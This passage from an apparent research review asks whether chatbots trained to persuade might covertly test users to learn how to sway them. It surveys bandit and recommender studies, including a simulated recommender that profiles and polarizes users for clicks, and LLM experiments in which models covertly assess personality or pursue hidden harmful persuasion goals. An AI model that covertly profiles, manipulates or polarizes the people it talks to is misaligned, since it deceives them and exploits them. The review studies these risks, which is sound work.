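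However, removing the incentive to explore doesn't always stop a model from exploring. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to play three-lever slot machines and find its way across grids. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1, the model scored 0.70 on slot machines that stayed the same for 30 rounds on average. It scored about 0 when the machine changed after almost every round, or when the model's context was too short to hold earlier results. When training ignored all later rounds, the model still explored the slot machines and scored about as well. Its choices were close to random at first and became more consistent as evidence built up, which Rentschler and Roberts liken to Thompson sampling. On the grids, where exploring takes several steps, the same change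 lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41. A chatbot rewarded only for its next reply could therefore still vary its attempts at persuasion, but such accidental variety is a poor explanation for why it would ask a question that has no immediate payoff.

A second condition is that users differ in a way the chatbot can't already observe. If every user were the same type, the chatbot's belief about a user's type would start out certain, and no answer from the user could change it.

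Testing a user to choose a tactic is useful only if the best tactic depends on the user's type. In the renovation example, if citing engineers persuaded 29 percent of deferential users instead of 50, citing savings would be the better choice for everyone. The types would still respond very differently to engineers, but knowing a user's type would not help the chatbot choose a tactic. This requirement is especially hard to meet for persuadability, because a trait that makes some people easier to persuade by every tactic doesn't help the chatbot choose between them, although it could help it decide how long to keep trying.

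The last condition is that the model asks enough of these questions during training for their benefit to be detectable. Suppose the reward comes once, at the end, and a perfectly revealing question raises success from 30 to 34 percent. It would take about 1,100 conversations with the question and as many without it for that difference to be twice its standard error. If the answers were right 80 percent of the time, it would take about 6,700 of each. Large training runs can include that many conversations, but only if the model already asks this kind of question often enough.

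The model must also already be able to use the answers. If it acted on a perfect answer only a quarter of the time and otherwise cited savings, the gain would shrink from 4 points per turn to 1, and the question would need 30 turns to break even. Training would then teach the model to stop asking before it had learned to use what it heard. Norman and Clune (2023) demonstrated this problem in *First-Explore, then Exploit* with a slot machine whose first lever always paid better than average but was never the best. Finding the best lever meant giving up a good payout for a while, much as asking means giving up a turn of the generic tactic. A network trained by the *RL²* method earned 56 points, compared with 123 for Thompson sampling, and longer training did not help. Norman and Clune then trained one policy only to explore and another only to exploit, and the combination earned 128 points.

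Their networks started from random weights, whereas a chat model already has some ability to use what people say about themselves, so it may be less likely to fall into the trap. But Wan and colleagues describe a similar obstacle in conversation. When most users are of one type, a model can earn a fairly high reward by suiting the majority and stop exploring what the minority prefers. Wan and colleagues add a reward for learning about the user, and they cite a theorem that such a bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged if it has a particular form. At each turn, it must equal the discounted new value of some score of the model's belief about the user, minus the score's old value. So if a bonus of this form produces testing that ordinary training did not, the ordinary reward may already have favored testing, but training failed to find it.

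### Why a model might not need to test

A model doesn't need to test users if it can learn enough from the cues they give unprompted. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, studied a greedy contextual bandit, which never explores on purpose. They proved that with two actions, its regret can grow as slowly as that of the best exploring algorithms if people vary enough. Whatever the algorithm currently estimates, the group it assigns to each action must include many different kinds of people, so that it keeps learning about both actions without experimenting. Otherwise, it can keep choosing the worse action. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) builds on this line of work and likewise finds that exploration is necessary in the worst case but often avoidable.

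In practice the condition may be easy to meet. Bastani and colleagues report that a later study by Bietti and others compared algorithms on 524 datasets, and the greedy algorithm beat a wide range of alternatives on more than 400 of them.

The greedy algorithm handles each person only once, however. It learns which action suits people who display a certain cue, but it can't learn anything about a person that the cues leave out. In the renovation example, a stray remark about a surgeon might identify deferential users with 80 percent accuracy without a test question. That would capture 1.6 of the 4 points that full knowledge is worth. The remaining 2.4 are spread unevenly. When the remark suggests deference, the odds that the user is deferential are even, and a perfectly revealing question is still worth asking if at least 8 turns follow. When the remark suggests the opposite, the question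 is worth asking only if at least 26 turns follow. Such cues therefore make testing worthwhile less often, mostly because some people's type is already fairly clear.

A model can also learn during training, across many users, which appeals work on which types of people. It can then tailor its appeals after deployment without testing the user. This is easier to learn than testing, because each appeal is rewarded directly. But it doesn't let the model identify a new user's type when the cues are ambiguous. Testing has an advantage only in that case, so an experiment that looks for testing should use simulated users whose type is hard to guess from their opening message.

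### Recommender systems that change their users

Before chatbots were widely used, researchers raised similar concerns about recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos people see. Their work deals mainly with the other half of Kenton and colleagues' definition, the incentive to influence. A system trained to get clicks can do so by learning what users like or by changing them so they are easier to please.

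Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behavior is present if the behavior would increase performance, revealed if the learner would pick up the behavior given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner does it. Short-sighted training, which rewards only immediate results, is one way to keep an incentive from being revealed. To test this, they built a game in which one move gains half a point immediately but loses a full point on the next turn. Learners trained only on the immediate reward almost always took the half point, as intended.

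When Krueger and colleagues trained many such learners side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best, the learners now often gave up the immediate gain for the later one, although each was still training on immediate reward alone. In a toy news recommender, the same selection process improved accuracy but also caused larger changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. Moving learners between copies of the environment prevented the problem in the simple game but not in the recommender.

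This matters for chatbots because companies also select among models. Meta's seven-day tests of new models could favor a model whose questions help it later in the week, even if its training rewarded only single replies. The selection pressure would be much weaker than in the simulations, though, because Krueger and colleagues saw the effect most with large populations and frequent selection, and Meta deployed only a handful of models after launch.

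Rewarding long-term results directly has a larger effect. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared two recommenders on simulated users whose tastes changed in response to what they saw. One maximized immediate engagement, and the other maximized engagement over the whole interaction. The long-term system achieved more engagement (7.49 versus 5.71) and pushed users' tastes toward a single point where their choices were easier to predict. The short-term system moved tastes in the same direction, but less. When the long-term system was also penalized for unwanted shifts, tastes stayed much closer to where they had started, and engagement fell to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues chose a setup in which changing users' tastes would increase engagement, and they say that not every real setting has this property.

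*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes the simulation closest to active testing. The system made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a point for every click. Seeing content from the opposing side made a partisan user more likely to click on their own side's content later. Nobody told the system about this effect or asked it to classify users.

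With left-wing users, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing items, which Kasirzadeh and Evans interpret as profiling. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing items, which these users rarely clicked. In the second half it got clicks on left-wing items from the users, who were now more partisan. It did the same with right-wing users, with the political sides swapped, and showed centrist content to centrists. It followed the same three phases with users it had not been trained on.

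The early items could also earn clicks, so showing them doesn't prove that the system chose them to learn about the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans say a system exploits its influence on users if it would have learned to act differently in a world where its recommendations couldn't change anyone's preferences. Active testing could be defined similarly, by comparing the system with one trained in a world where early clicks revealed nothing about the user.

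The profiling and polarizing strategy earned rewards similar to those of a crude rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with the source that had drawn the most clicks per item. Yet training arrived at the strategy each time Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated it. They had deliberately used a simple learning method that provably converges on the best strategy, however small its advantage. Training a large language model is not guaranteed to find the best strategy.

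## Whether persuadability can be measured in an individual

Asking the homeowner about experts is useful to a chatbot only if the answer predicts how the homeowner will respond to persuasion. Whether any answer could predict this depends partly on what "persuadable" means. It can mean general yielding, a tendency to go along with almost any message. It can also mean responsiveness to a particular tactic, such as an appeal to authority, or openness on one topic, as when someone is ready to change their mind about heat pumps but not about politics.

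Openness on one topic isn't a persuadability trait, because it may not last or carry over to other topics. But a chatbot selling heat pumps would need that openness to last only until the conversation ends. An adaptive test could measure any of the three, if what it measures stays fairly stable and predicts what people do, not just what they say about themselves.

### Asking people how persuadable they are

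Most persuadability questionnaires are based on the psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles of persuasion. People tend to return favors (reciprocity), value what is rare (scarcity), defer to experts and superiors (authority), stick to what they have said (commitment), do what others do (social proof) and agree with people they like (liking). Cialdini later added a seventh principle, unity, which is the influence of a shared identity.

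*Adaptive persuasive systems* (Kaptein, De Ruyter and colleagues, 2012) introduced the Susceptibility to Persuasion Scale, which asks people how far they agree with statements like "I always follow advice from my general practitioner." In *Exploring susceptibility measures to persuasion* (2020), Vargheese, Collinson and Masthoff gave its 32 questions and ten new ones about unity to 302 online workers. If susceptibility to each persuasion principle is a separate trait, a person's answers about authority should resemble each other more than they resemble their answers about liking. They found such clusters for unity, commitment, social proof, reciprocity and scarcity, but the authority and liking questions overlapped so much with the others that the researchers had to drop all of them. The five remaining scales had reliabilities between 0.73 and 0.89, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent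 answers.

The failure with authority matters because the chatbot would be testing deference to experts in the heat-pump conversation. The failure may be partly because the authority questions cover obeying a boss, believing a professor and following a doctor's advice, and many people do one but not another. Similarly, the homeowner's obedience to a surgeon may reveal little about how they regard heating engineers.

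Even consistent answers may not predict behavior. At the end of their survey, Vargheese and colleagues invited people to take an optional personality test, using an appeal based on one randomly chosen principle, and about 53 percent took the test. For each of the five measurable principles, people who complied with the matching appeal had not scored significantly higher on that principle than people who ignored it. Each comparison involved only 32 to 59 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. When all the appeals were pooled, people who scored higher on unity, scarcity or social proof were slightly more likely to comply. The scores therefore looked more like a weak measure of a general tendency to comply, or of helpfulness, than a guide to which tactic to use on a particular person.

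However, Kaptein, Markopoulos and colleagues (2009) found in *Can You Be Persuaded?* that people's susceptibility to persuasion was related to whether they complied with a request that came with a persuasive cue.

An older measure is need for cognition, a person's inclination to think hard about things. People who score high on it respond more to the strength of an argument, while people who score low rely more on cues such as whether they like the speaker. The score helps predict what kind of message will work on someone rather than how persuadable they are. According to Kaptein and van Halteren, it is predictive mainly when a choice has moderate personal relevance, and replacing a boiler may matter too much to the homeowner to qualify. They also cite a meta-analysis that found mixed results on the effects of argument strength.

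### Trying tactics and recording the response

A researcher can measure how a person responds to each tactic by trying it on them more than once, rather than asking them about themselves. In *Heterogeneity in the effects of online persuasion* (Kaptein and Eckles, 2012), 179 students rated science-fiction novels, each shown with a reason for its selection. Some reasons appealed to social proof ("Over a million copies sold!"), some to authority or scarcity, and some were neutral. Social proof and authority raised ratings on average, but the estimated effect of social proof was negative for 41 percent of the students, and significantly so for 13 percent. Kaptein and Eckles expect the 41 percent to be too high, because the individual estimates were uncertain and a student's mood that day could have affected them.

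A single number for overall persuadability did not fit the ratings well, because some students responded well to one tactic and badly to another. To test whether such differences last, Kaptein and Eckles had 70 students rate books in an online shop in three sessions about a week apart. The students still differed consistently in which tactics raised their ratings. Personality measures, including need for cognition, explained only a small part of the variation. A chatbot might therefore learn more by trying tactics on a user than by asking about the user's personality.

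*Actual Persuasiveness* (Ciocarlan, Masthoff and Oren, 2019) measured choices instead of ratings. In the study, 130 people played a text adventure in which seven characters needed help. Each character's request used a different one of Cialdini's principles of persuasion. For example, one character had done the player a favor, and another was someone the king wanted the player to help. Players chose one character at a time, and the order of their choices ranked the seven principles for each player. About a third first chose the character who had done them a favor, and 28 percent left the character the king wanted them to help until last.

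When 55 of the players returned a week later, their new rankings resembled their old ones. The correlation between the two weeks was highest for commitment, at 0.66, and lowest for reciprocity, at 0.35. For authority it was 0.46, so the first week's ranking accounted for about 21 percent of the variation in the second. That is enough to suggest a real preference, but too little to predict one person's choice with much confidence. Because the players could not refuse everyone, the game shows which appeals they preferred, but not whether any would have worked alone.

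### Systems that build a persuasion profile

Maurits Kaptein and his collaborators have built systems that choose tactics for individual users. Each system relies on a persuasion profile, which *Means based adaptive persuasive systems* (Kaptein, Duplinsky and Markopoulos, 2011) defines as a set of estimates of how susceptible one user is to each persuasive strategy.

Kaptein, De Ruyter and colleagues tested an explicit, questionnaire-based profile in the same work that introduced the susceptibility scale. Participants filled in the scale, then received daily text messages urging them to snack less. Some received the type of appeal that best suited their scores, some the type that suited them worst, and some a random mixture. In the original analysis of 73 people, the best-suited messages reduced snacking more than either alternative.

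Mayer, Thiesse and Fleisch (2014), in *Persuasive Messages*, reanalyzed data from the same trial and reached a different conclusion. They kept only the 55 people who had made at least two diary entries both before and during the messages, and allowed for differences in people's initial snacking habits. Unhealthy snacks fell from 1.10 to 0.65 a day with well-suited messages and from 1.14 to 0.47 with random ones. With badly suited messages, they went from 1.21 to 1.27, which was not a significant change.

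Well-suited and random messages both did significantly better than badly suited ones, but did not differ significantly from each other. The questionnaire seems to have been more useful for ruling out a bad tactic than for finding the best one. Mayer and colleagues suspect that people tire of hearing the same kind of appeal every day, which would reduce the benefit of a good match. But they go too far in calling the two treatments equally effective, because with about 20 people in each group, the data are compatible with well-suited messages preventing anywhere from 0.7 fewer to 0.2 more snacks a day than random ones.

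An implicit profile is based on behavior and needs no questionnaire. According to Kaptein and van Halteren, the system must be able to recognize the user from one occasion to the next, pursue the same goal by different tactics, and measure whether each attempt worked. They imagine a screen beside a revolving door that encourages people to save heat by using that door instead of a sliding one. A camera recognizes each visitor and records which door they take, and the screen shows whichever message has worked best on that visitor.

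A chatbot meets the first two requirements easily within a conversation, since it has the whole transcript and can phrase a suggestion in many ways. It has more trouble measuring success. If the homeowner writes "That makes sense," the chatbot can't tell whether they are persuaded or merely polite, and it will rarely find out whether they bought the heat pump. The chatbot could cite both the engineers and the neighbors instead of choosing between them, but Kaptein and van Halteren point to earlier research in which combining several tactics did not necessarily increase compliance.

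### How the email system updated its estimates

In Kaptein and van Halteren's trial of email reminders, the profile contained an expected success rate μ for each tactic and a weight *M*, the number of observations that this expectation counts for. If a tactic then succeeds *k* times in *n* attempts, the new estimate is

(*k* + *M*μ) / (*n* + *M*)

They set the starting estimate for the appeal to authority at 0.52 with a variance of 0.1, which gives it the weight of about 1.5 observations. A single upload of the user's activity data would therefore raise the estimate to about 0.71, and a single ignored email would lower it to about 0.31, which is below the starting estimates for social proof (0.50), scarcity (0.47) and the standard reminder (0.39).

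The starting estimates were too optimistic, because only about a quarter of the reminders led to an upload. The first try of a tactic usually failed, which made the untried tactics look better. The system would therefore have spent the first few of each user's roughly nine emails rotating through the tactics, much as random selection does.

Kaptein and van Halteren randomly assigned the 1,129 users to four groups. The table shows how often users in each group uploaded data within a day of opening a reminder, how much each further reminder reduced the odds of an upload, and how many users had dropped out by the end. The reductions in the odds come from a statistical model that assumes every group started with the same success rate.

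| Group | Uploads | Reduction in odds per reminder | Dropouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reminder | 28.5% | 5.3% | 25.1% |
| Appeal to authority | 24.2% | 5.7% | 26.0% |
| Random tactics | 25.6% | 3.7% | 20.8% |
| Adaptive tactics | 26.3% | 1.5% | 18.9% |

The adaptive group had the fewest dropouts, but the differences in dropout among the four groups could be due to chance (p = .15). The difference in rate of decline between the adaptive and random groups could also be due to chance. The appeal to authority had the lowest success rate, even though 80 people who rated the messages beforehand had found it the most motivating. This suggests that people may not know what persuades them, but the groups' overall success rates did not differ significantly.

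The trial did find evidence that users differ in how they respond to tactics. A model in which each user could respond differently to each tactic fit the data significantly better than one in which all users responded alike (p = .006). With enough responses from each user, it would probably be possible to learn something about these individual differences.

Online shops can collect more responses. Kaptein (2011), in *Adaptive Persuasive Messages in an E-Commerce Setting*, built a system that used Bayesian learning to update its customer profiles, and found that it brought in more revenue than a non-adaptive version. *Dynamically Adapting Sales Influence Tactics in E-Commerce* also reports higher revenue in a field experiment. Kaptein, McFarland and Parvinen (2018), in *Automated adaptive selling*, found in three field studies that customers clicked significantly more often with adaptive selling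 than with non-adaptive selling.

These results, from real customers, are the most favorable for persuasion profiles. But an adaptive system also varies its messages, and in both the snacking and the email trials, varying the messages without a profile did about as well as using one. A comparison with randomly varied tactics is therefore needed to show that the gain came from learning about the customer.

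### What chatbots can infer about personality

Language models can also learn about people from what those people write. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024), 566 people in the United States each sent 15 messages to a chatbot based on GPT-4. GPT-4 then read the transcripts and estimated each person's Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Peters and colleagues compared these estimates with the participants' answers to a 60-item questionnaire.

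The researchers gave the chatbot one of three instructions. When they told it only to be a helpful assistant, the average correlation between its estimates and the questionnaire was 0.12. The correlation was 0.22 when they told it to get to know the user, and 0.44 when they told it to assess the user's personality through natural conversation without revealing that it was doing so. Asking participants to chat, rather than to use the chatbot as they normally would, made no significant difference.

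The last instruction effectively asks for covert testing, and the result shows that a language model can do this when told to. Most of the useful information came from the chatbot's questions. The information it gathered as an ordinary assistant explained little more than 1 percent of the variation in a typical trait, compared with about 20 percent when it encouraged people to talk about themselves.

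Even 20 percent reduces the uncertainty about a trait by only about a tenth, roughly as much as four yes-or-no questions with a discrimination of 0.5 would. However, the chatbot estimated five traits at once, and its estimates may have been somewhat better than the correlation suggests, because the questionnaire has errors of its own. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and newer models may ask better questions and infer more from the answers, though no model can infer much about a user who reveals little.

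Participants rated the conversations with a hidden assessment about as natural, pleasant and engaging as those in which the chatbot was just getting to know them. They generally preferred both to the helpful assistant, except on the quality of answers. Training on user ratings might therefore encourage personal questions because people enjoy them, whether or not the model uses the replies, so an increase in such questions after training would be weak evidence that the model is testing users.

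Personality is also not the same as persuadability. In the adventure game, no personality trait had a correlation above 0.25 with the ranking of any principle. If a chatbot's estimate of a trait correlated at 0.44 with the trait itself, and the trait correlated at 0.25 with a user's response to a tactic, the estimate would correlate with the response at only about 0.11, accounting for about 1 percent of the variation. For the ordinary assistant, the correlation would be about 0.03. These figures assume that the chatbot learns about persuadability only through personality. It might do better by looking directly for signs of persuadability, such as the remark about the surgeon, but Peters and colleagues did not test that.

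### How much people differ

Some researchers doubt that people's responses to persuasion vary enough for profiling to achieve much. The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues in his book *Persuasion in Parallel* that people with opposing political views usually move in the same direction, and by similar amounts, when they receive the same information. *Polarization on Social Media* describes an experiment that fits this view. The researchers measured the opinions of people recruited on Facebook before and after showing them arguments from different ideological positions. People tended to move towards the opposing opinions they were shown.

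If everyone responded in the same way, a chatbot would only need to find the best message and use it on everybody. But even if conservatives and liberals changed their views by the same amount on average, individuals within each group could vary widely. An ordinary experiment can't measure this variation directly, because each person either sees the message or doesn't, and researchers can't observe how the same person would have responded otherwise. They can only compare groups defined by something they have measured, such as party or age.

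Repeated trials on the same people, like those of Kaptein and Eckles, avoid part of this problem. Mayer and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which reminding people of a previous commitment made them more likely to comply if they valued consistency and less likely if they didn't. A sceptic can reply that much of this evidence concerns brief cues and small decisions, such as how to rate a novel. People may react differently to "Over a million copies sold!" but similarly to a good argument about heating costs. Both sides could be right about the kinds of persuasion they have studied.

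As a rough calculation, suppose that two tactics each succeed 30 percent of the time on average, but that the difference between them varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A chatbot that always knew which tactic suited the user better would succeed about 34 percent of the time. With imperfect knowledge, that gain of about 4 points is multiplied by the correlation between the chatbot's estimate and the true difference. A correlation of 0.46, like the one between the two weeks' rankings of authority, would give a gain of about 1.8 points. A correlation of 0.11, which might come from inferring personality, would give about 0.4 points.

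If asking a question uses up a turn worth 30 points, the chatbot would need about 17 later turns to make up the loss with the better estimate, and nearly 70 with the worse one. If people's responses varied half as much, both numbers would double. Few conversations about heat pumps last that long, so asking about a user's character would rarely be worthwhile unless the reward depended on a single decision at the end.

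Openness on one topic may be more useful to measure. Mayer and colleagues cite a review of 57 studies of health messages in which tailored messages generally did better than untailored ones. The most effective tailoring drew on factors such as people's attitudes, their confidence that they could change and their readiness to do so. In the heat-pump conversation, the chatbot could ask, "What's holding you back?" The homeowner's answer might reveal more about how to persuade them than their answer to a question about experts would.

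## Experiments on how much knowing the person helps a chatbot persuade

In several persuasion experiments, researchers gave chatbots information about people, so the chatbots didn't have to use turns asking for it. If that information helps only a little, a chatbot that had to collect it would gain even less, unless its questions uncovered something more useful.

### What a ready-made profile adds

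*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of these experiments, in which 19 language models tried to persuade British adults on 707 political issues. It reports 76,977 participants, but a later version of the paper puts the number of different people at 42,357 because some took part more than once.

Each participant rated a policy from 0 to 100, explained the rating, and then talked with a model for two to ten turns, seven on average. The model had instructions to persuade the participant without revealing this goal. Participants then rated the policy again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

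The researchers decided at random whether to personalize a conversation, and they tried three ways of doing it:

1. They put the participant's initial rating and written reasons into the model's prompt.
2. They fine-tuned models on earlier conversations, about half of which came with the participant's rating, reasons and nine other facts, such as age, party and trust in AI.
3. They gave the same facts to a reward model, which predicted how persuasive each possible reply would be and chose among them.

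On average, personalization added 0.43 percentage points to an effect of 8.5 points, an improvement of about 5 percent. Estimates for individual methods and experiments ranged from −0.20 to 0.94 points. The two highest came from open-source models with a personalized reward model. But in the last experiment, which used commercial models, a personalized reward model added only 0.35 points, which could easily be due to chance.

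Even without a profile, the models could read what participants wrote and adapt to it. The 0.43 points are therefore the gain from a profile beyond what the models could passively infer, and a covert tester would be looking for the same kind of gain. However, these profiles described people's opinions and backgrounds, not which tactics work on them, so a good measure of persuadability might increase persuasion more.

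In a rough calculation that assumes persuasion builds up evenly over seven turns, each turn contributes about 1.2 points, and such a profile adds about a third as much. A chatbot that gave up a full turn to get the profile would lose more persuasion than it gained, although it would lose less if it asked its question in the same message as an argument.

An average can also include large effects on a few people. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, the model singled out a vulnerable 2 percent of users. If 2 percent of Hackenburg and colleagues' participants had accounted for the entire benefit of personalization, the benefit would have been more than 20 points for each of them. The results don't suggest anything so extreme, but the average alone doesn't rule it out.

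More detailed profiles don't seem to help much either. In the PUPPET study, reported in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in the United States and Britain discussed an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In four of the six conditions, the model had a hidden goal, which was either harmful, such as making the user more dependent on AI, or in the user's interest. In two of those four, the model also received a profile of the user's personality, moral values and life goals, with instructions to exploit it but never mention it. In the last two conditions, the model was a neutral assistant, with a profile in one and without in the other.

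Harmful goals shifted beliefs more than beneficial ones. But models with profiles were not significantly more persuasive than models without them (p = .35), whether the goal was harmful or beneficial. The neutral assistant had little effect on beliefs in either version.

The models did use the profiles. In a small sample of conversations, human raters scored the personalized ones 3.8 out of 5 for personalization and the generic ones 2.0. But belief change varied widely from person to person, with a standard deviation of about 22 points. With roughly 345 people in each group, the comparison has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found.

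### Why some studies found larger gains

Other studies have reported more impressive results from personal data. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), people debated controversial issues over several rounds. According to Shen and colleagues, models given minimal demographic data were markedly more persuasive than humans. But that difference also includes the effects of the model's other advantages, such as knowing more facts. To measure what the data contributed, researchers have to compare the same model with and without the data.

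The type of data and the format of the message matter too. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) tested short ads and found that tailoring them to people's psychological traits could make the ads more persuasive in marketing, health and politics. An ad of 100 to 200 words has room for only one or two appeals, so the choice of appeals may matter a great deal. A chatbot can try several and answer objections as they come up. Interest in a product may also be easier to change than a long-held political opinion.

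Two studies of political persuasion compared tailored messages with good generic ones and found less benefit from tailoring. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts tested messages of about 200 words on issues such as sanctions and renewable energy. Shen and colleagues describe the additional gains from targeting as mixed, because the generic messages were already persuasive. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were much more persuasive than a single generic message.

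The larger experiment, by Hackenburg and colleagues, had a different result for interaction. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 3.6 points more. Part of that difference might come from the model learning about the person as they talk. But a conversation also lasts longer and contains more arguments than the message, so we can't tell from the difference how much the learning adds.

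### Facts, tactics and the choice of reply

Hackenburg and colleagues also varied how the models argued. A basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, while seven others each described a particular strategy. The basic prompt had an effect of 8.34 points. Telling the model to use facts and evidence raised this to 10.60, an increase about five times the benefit of personalization. The table compares each strategy with the basic prompt, averaged across the experiments with more weight on the more precise estimates.

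| Strategy in the prompt | Difference from the basic prompt (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Present new facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Switch freely among all the other strategies | +1.37 |
| Argue like a professional debater | +1.26 |
| Show that other people agree | +0.04 |
| Tell stories about people's experiences | −0.02 |
| Explore the person's moral values and appeal to them | −0.78 |
| Ask about the person's views first, then argue | −1.53 |

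The second row is the closest to a bandit algorithm. Its prompt instructed the model to switch between strategies based on which was most persuasive, but this did worse than instructing the model to use facts with everyone. Facts may work best on nearly everyone, which would leave little reason to test other strategies, or the models may have been poor at choosing strategies.

Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, by 0.30 points per additional claim across the different prompts. The average benefit of a profile was therefore about the same as that of one or two extra claims. The number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness between the experimental conditions. But more claims also meant more errors. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under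 the other prompts.

Hackenburg and colleagues expected that AI's ability to produce so much information almost instantly could make it more persuasive than even elite human persuaders. Their follow-up, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), found that AI out-persuaded debate champions, mainly because of how much information it supplied. In the heat-pump conversation, a few more facts about running costs might therefore persuade the homeowner more than a question about experts would.

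Hackenburg and colleagues also made the chatbots more persuasive with a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict belief change from the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted belief change. This raised the effect of the open-source models by 2.32 points, from 7.3. It raised the effect of commercial models by only 0.63 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike.

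This system picks the most persuasive of 12 candidate replies, regardless of how much it would reveal about the user. A system that actively tested users would also estimate how differently deferential and skeptical people would respond to each candidate, and how much their responses would help it later. Both systems could pick the same reply. If asking about experts usually led to more belief change by the end of the conversation, a reward model that predicted the final outcome would give that question a high score without measuring what it revealed.

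However, the conversations that trained the reward model came from models with no special training in persuasion. If those models made poor use of people's answers, their conversations would have contained little evidence that asking questions was worthwhile. The reward model may have succeeded simply by favoring replies with more information, since using it in the open-source models increased the number of factual claims by 1.15 per conversation.

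### Predicting how a person will respond

Shen and colleagues tested how well four language models could predict a person's response to persuasion. They gave the models the transcripts from their study and each person's initial belief, and asked them to predict the person's final belief. In a second round, the models also received the person's profile. The table shows how well the predicted changes in belief correlated with the actual changes.

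| Model | Without profile | With profile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.460 | 0.453 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.436 | 0.430 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.409 | 0.410 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.384 | 0.424 |

Only DeepSeek's correlation improved noticeably with the profile. The transcript may already have contained most of what the profile could add, or personality and demographics may have little to do with how people respond to a particular argument.

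The correlations show that the models had some predictive ability, but their individual predictions were poor. Beliefs changed by an average of 15.7 points in either direction, so always predicting no change would have given an average error of 15.7 points. Without profiles, GPT-4o's average error was 14.3 points, and Gemini and Llama did slightly worse than the no-change rule. The models could also read the whole conversation, including the person's reactions, which a persuader could not do. Some of their success may come from the initial belief alone, since a person who starts near 0 has little room to move down.

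Shen and colleagues also applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion to the same conversations. None of the methods' scores correlated well with how far people's beliefs moved, which isn't surprising, because a chatbot can use an obvious tactic and fail, or persuade someone with facts alone. The comparison also counted a change away from the chatbot's goal the same as a change toward it. Still, it shows that finding manipulative tactics in a transcript is a poor way to tell whether they worked.

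Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had people rate their belief after every message from a GPT-5 persuader. This shows how beliefs changed during the conversation, which can't be seen from ratings taken only before and after. They sorted 84 of these sequences of ratings into two groups by how the ratings changed over time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 44 people in one group ended 0.04 closer to the persuader's position. The 40 people in the other group moved by 0.44, shifting a lot early on and partly moving back later.

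A person's reaction to the first argument or two may show a tester whether that person is likely to change their view at all, without any questions about their character. If most of the change happens early, a question at the start takes up a turn when an argument would persuade more than it would near the end. But the answer to a question asked near the end would come too late to be of much use.

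The two groups may not be two kinds of people. Each person in Moore and colleagues' data had only one conversation, so those whose beliefs barely changed may have had firm views on that topic and might be easier to persuade on another. Repeatedly asking people for their belief may also have changed how they responded.

Moore and colleagues also looked at appeals to logic, emotion and authority. Among 32 people, messages that relied more on authority were associated with less persuasion (p = .048), as they were in 750 debates from the 2025 study by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (p = .031). The other two appeals had no clear association with persuasion in either dataset. These are only correlations, and a persuader may appeal to authority when someone is already resisting. But an appeal that reduces persuasion on average could still be worth using on a deferential minority if it works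 on them, as in the renovation example.

### What a chatbot can learn for itself

Nearly all of these studies either gave the model a profile or tested it without one. They didn't test whether a model could become more persuasive by collecting information about a person and then using it. Peters and colleagues studied the first half of that process by having a chatbot covertly assess people's personalities, but the chatbot didn't then try to persuade them.

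The last two strategies in Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison come closer. In one, based on deep canvassing, the model was told to begin with open-ended questions, follow up on the answers, and start arguing only once it understood the person's main view. In the other, it was told to explore the person's moral values and then present the issue in terms of those values. Both strategies had the model gather information from the user before using it to persuade them, and they were the only two that did significantly worse than the basic prompt. In the last of the three experiments, which used only commercial models, deep canvassing did 3.47 points worse.

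This is evidence that asking questions first can make a chatbot less persuasive, but it isn't a clean test of covert experiments. The questions were about the person's opinions and values, not about which tactics work on them. The deep canvassing prompt also told the model to validate people's emotions and help them reach their own conclusions, which may have left less room for facts. The model might have used the answers well and still been less persuasive because it presented fewer arguments. To separate these effects, researchers would need a group that answered the same questions but whose answers the model couldn't use.

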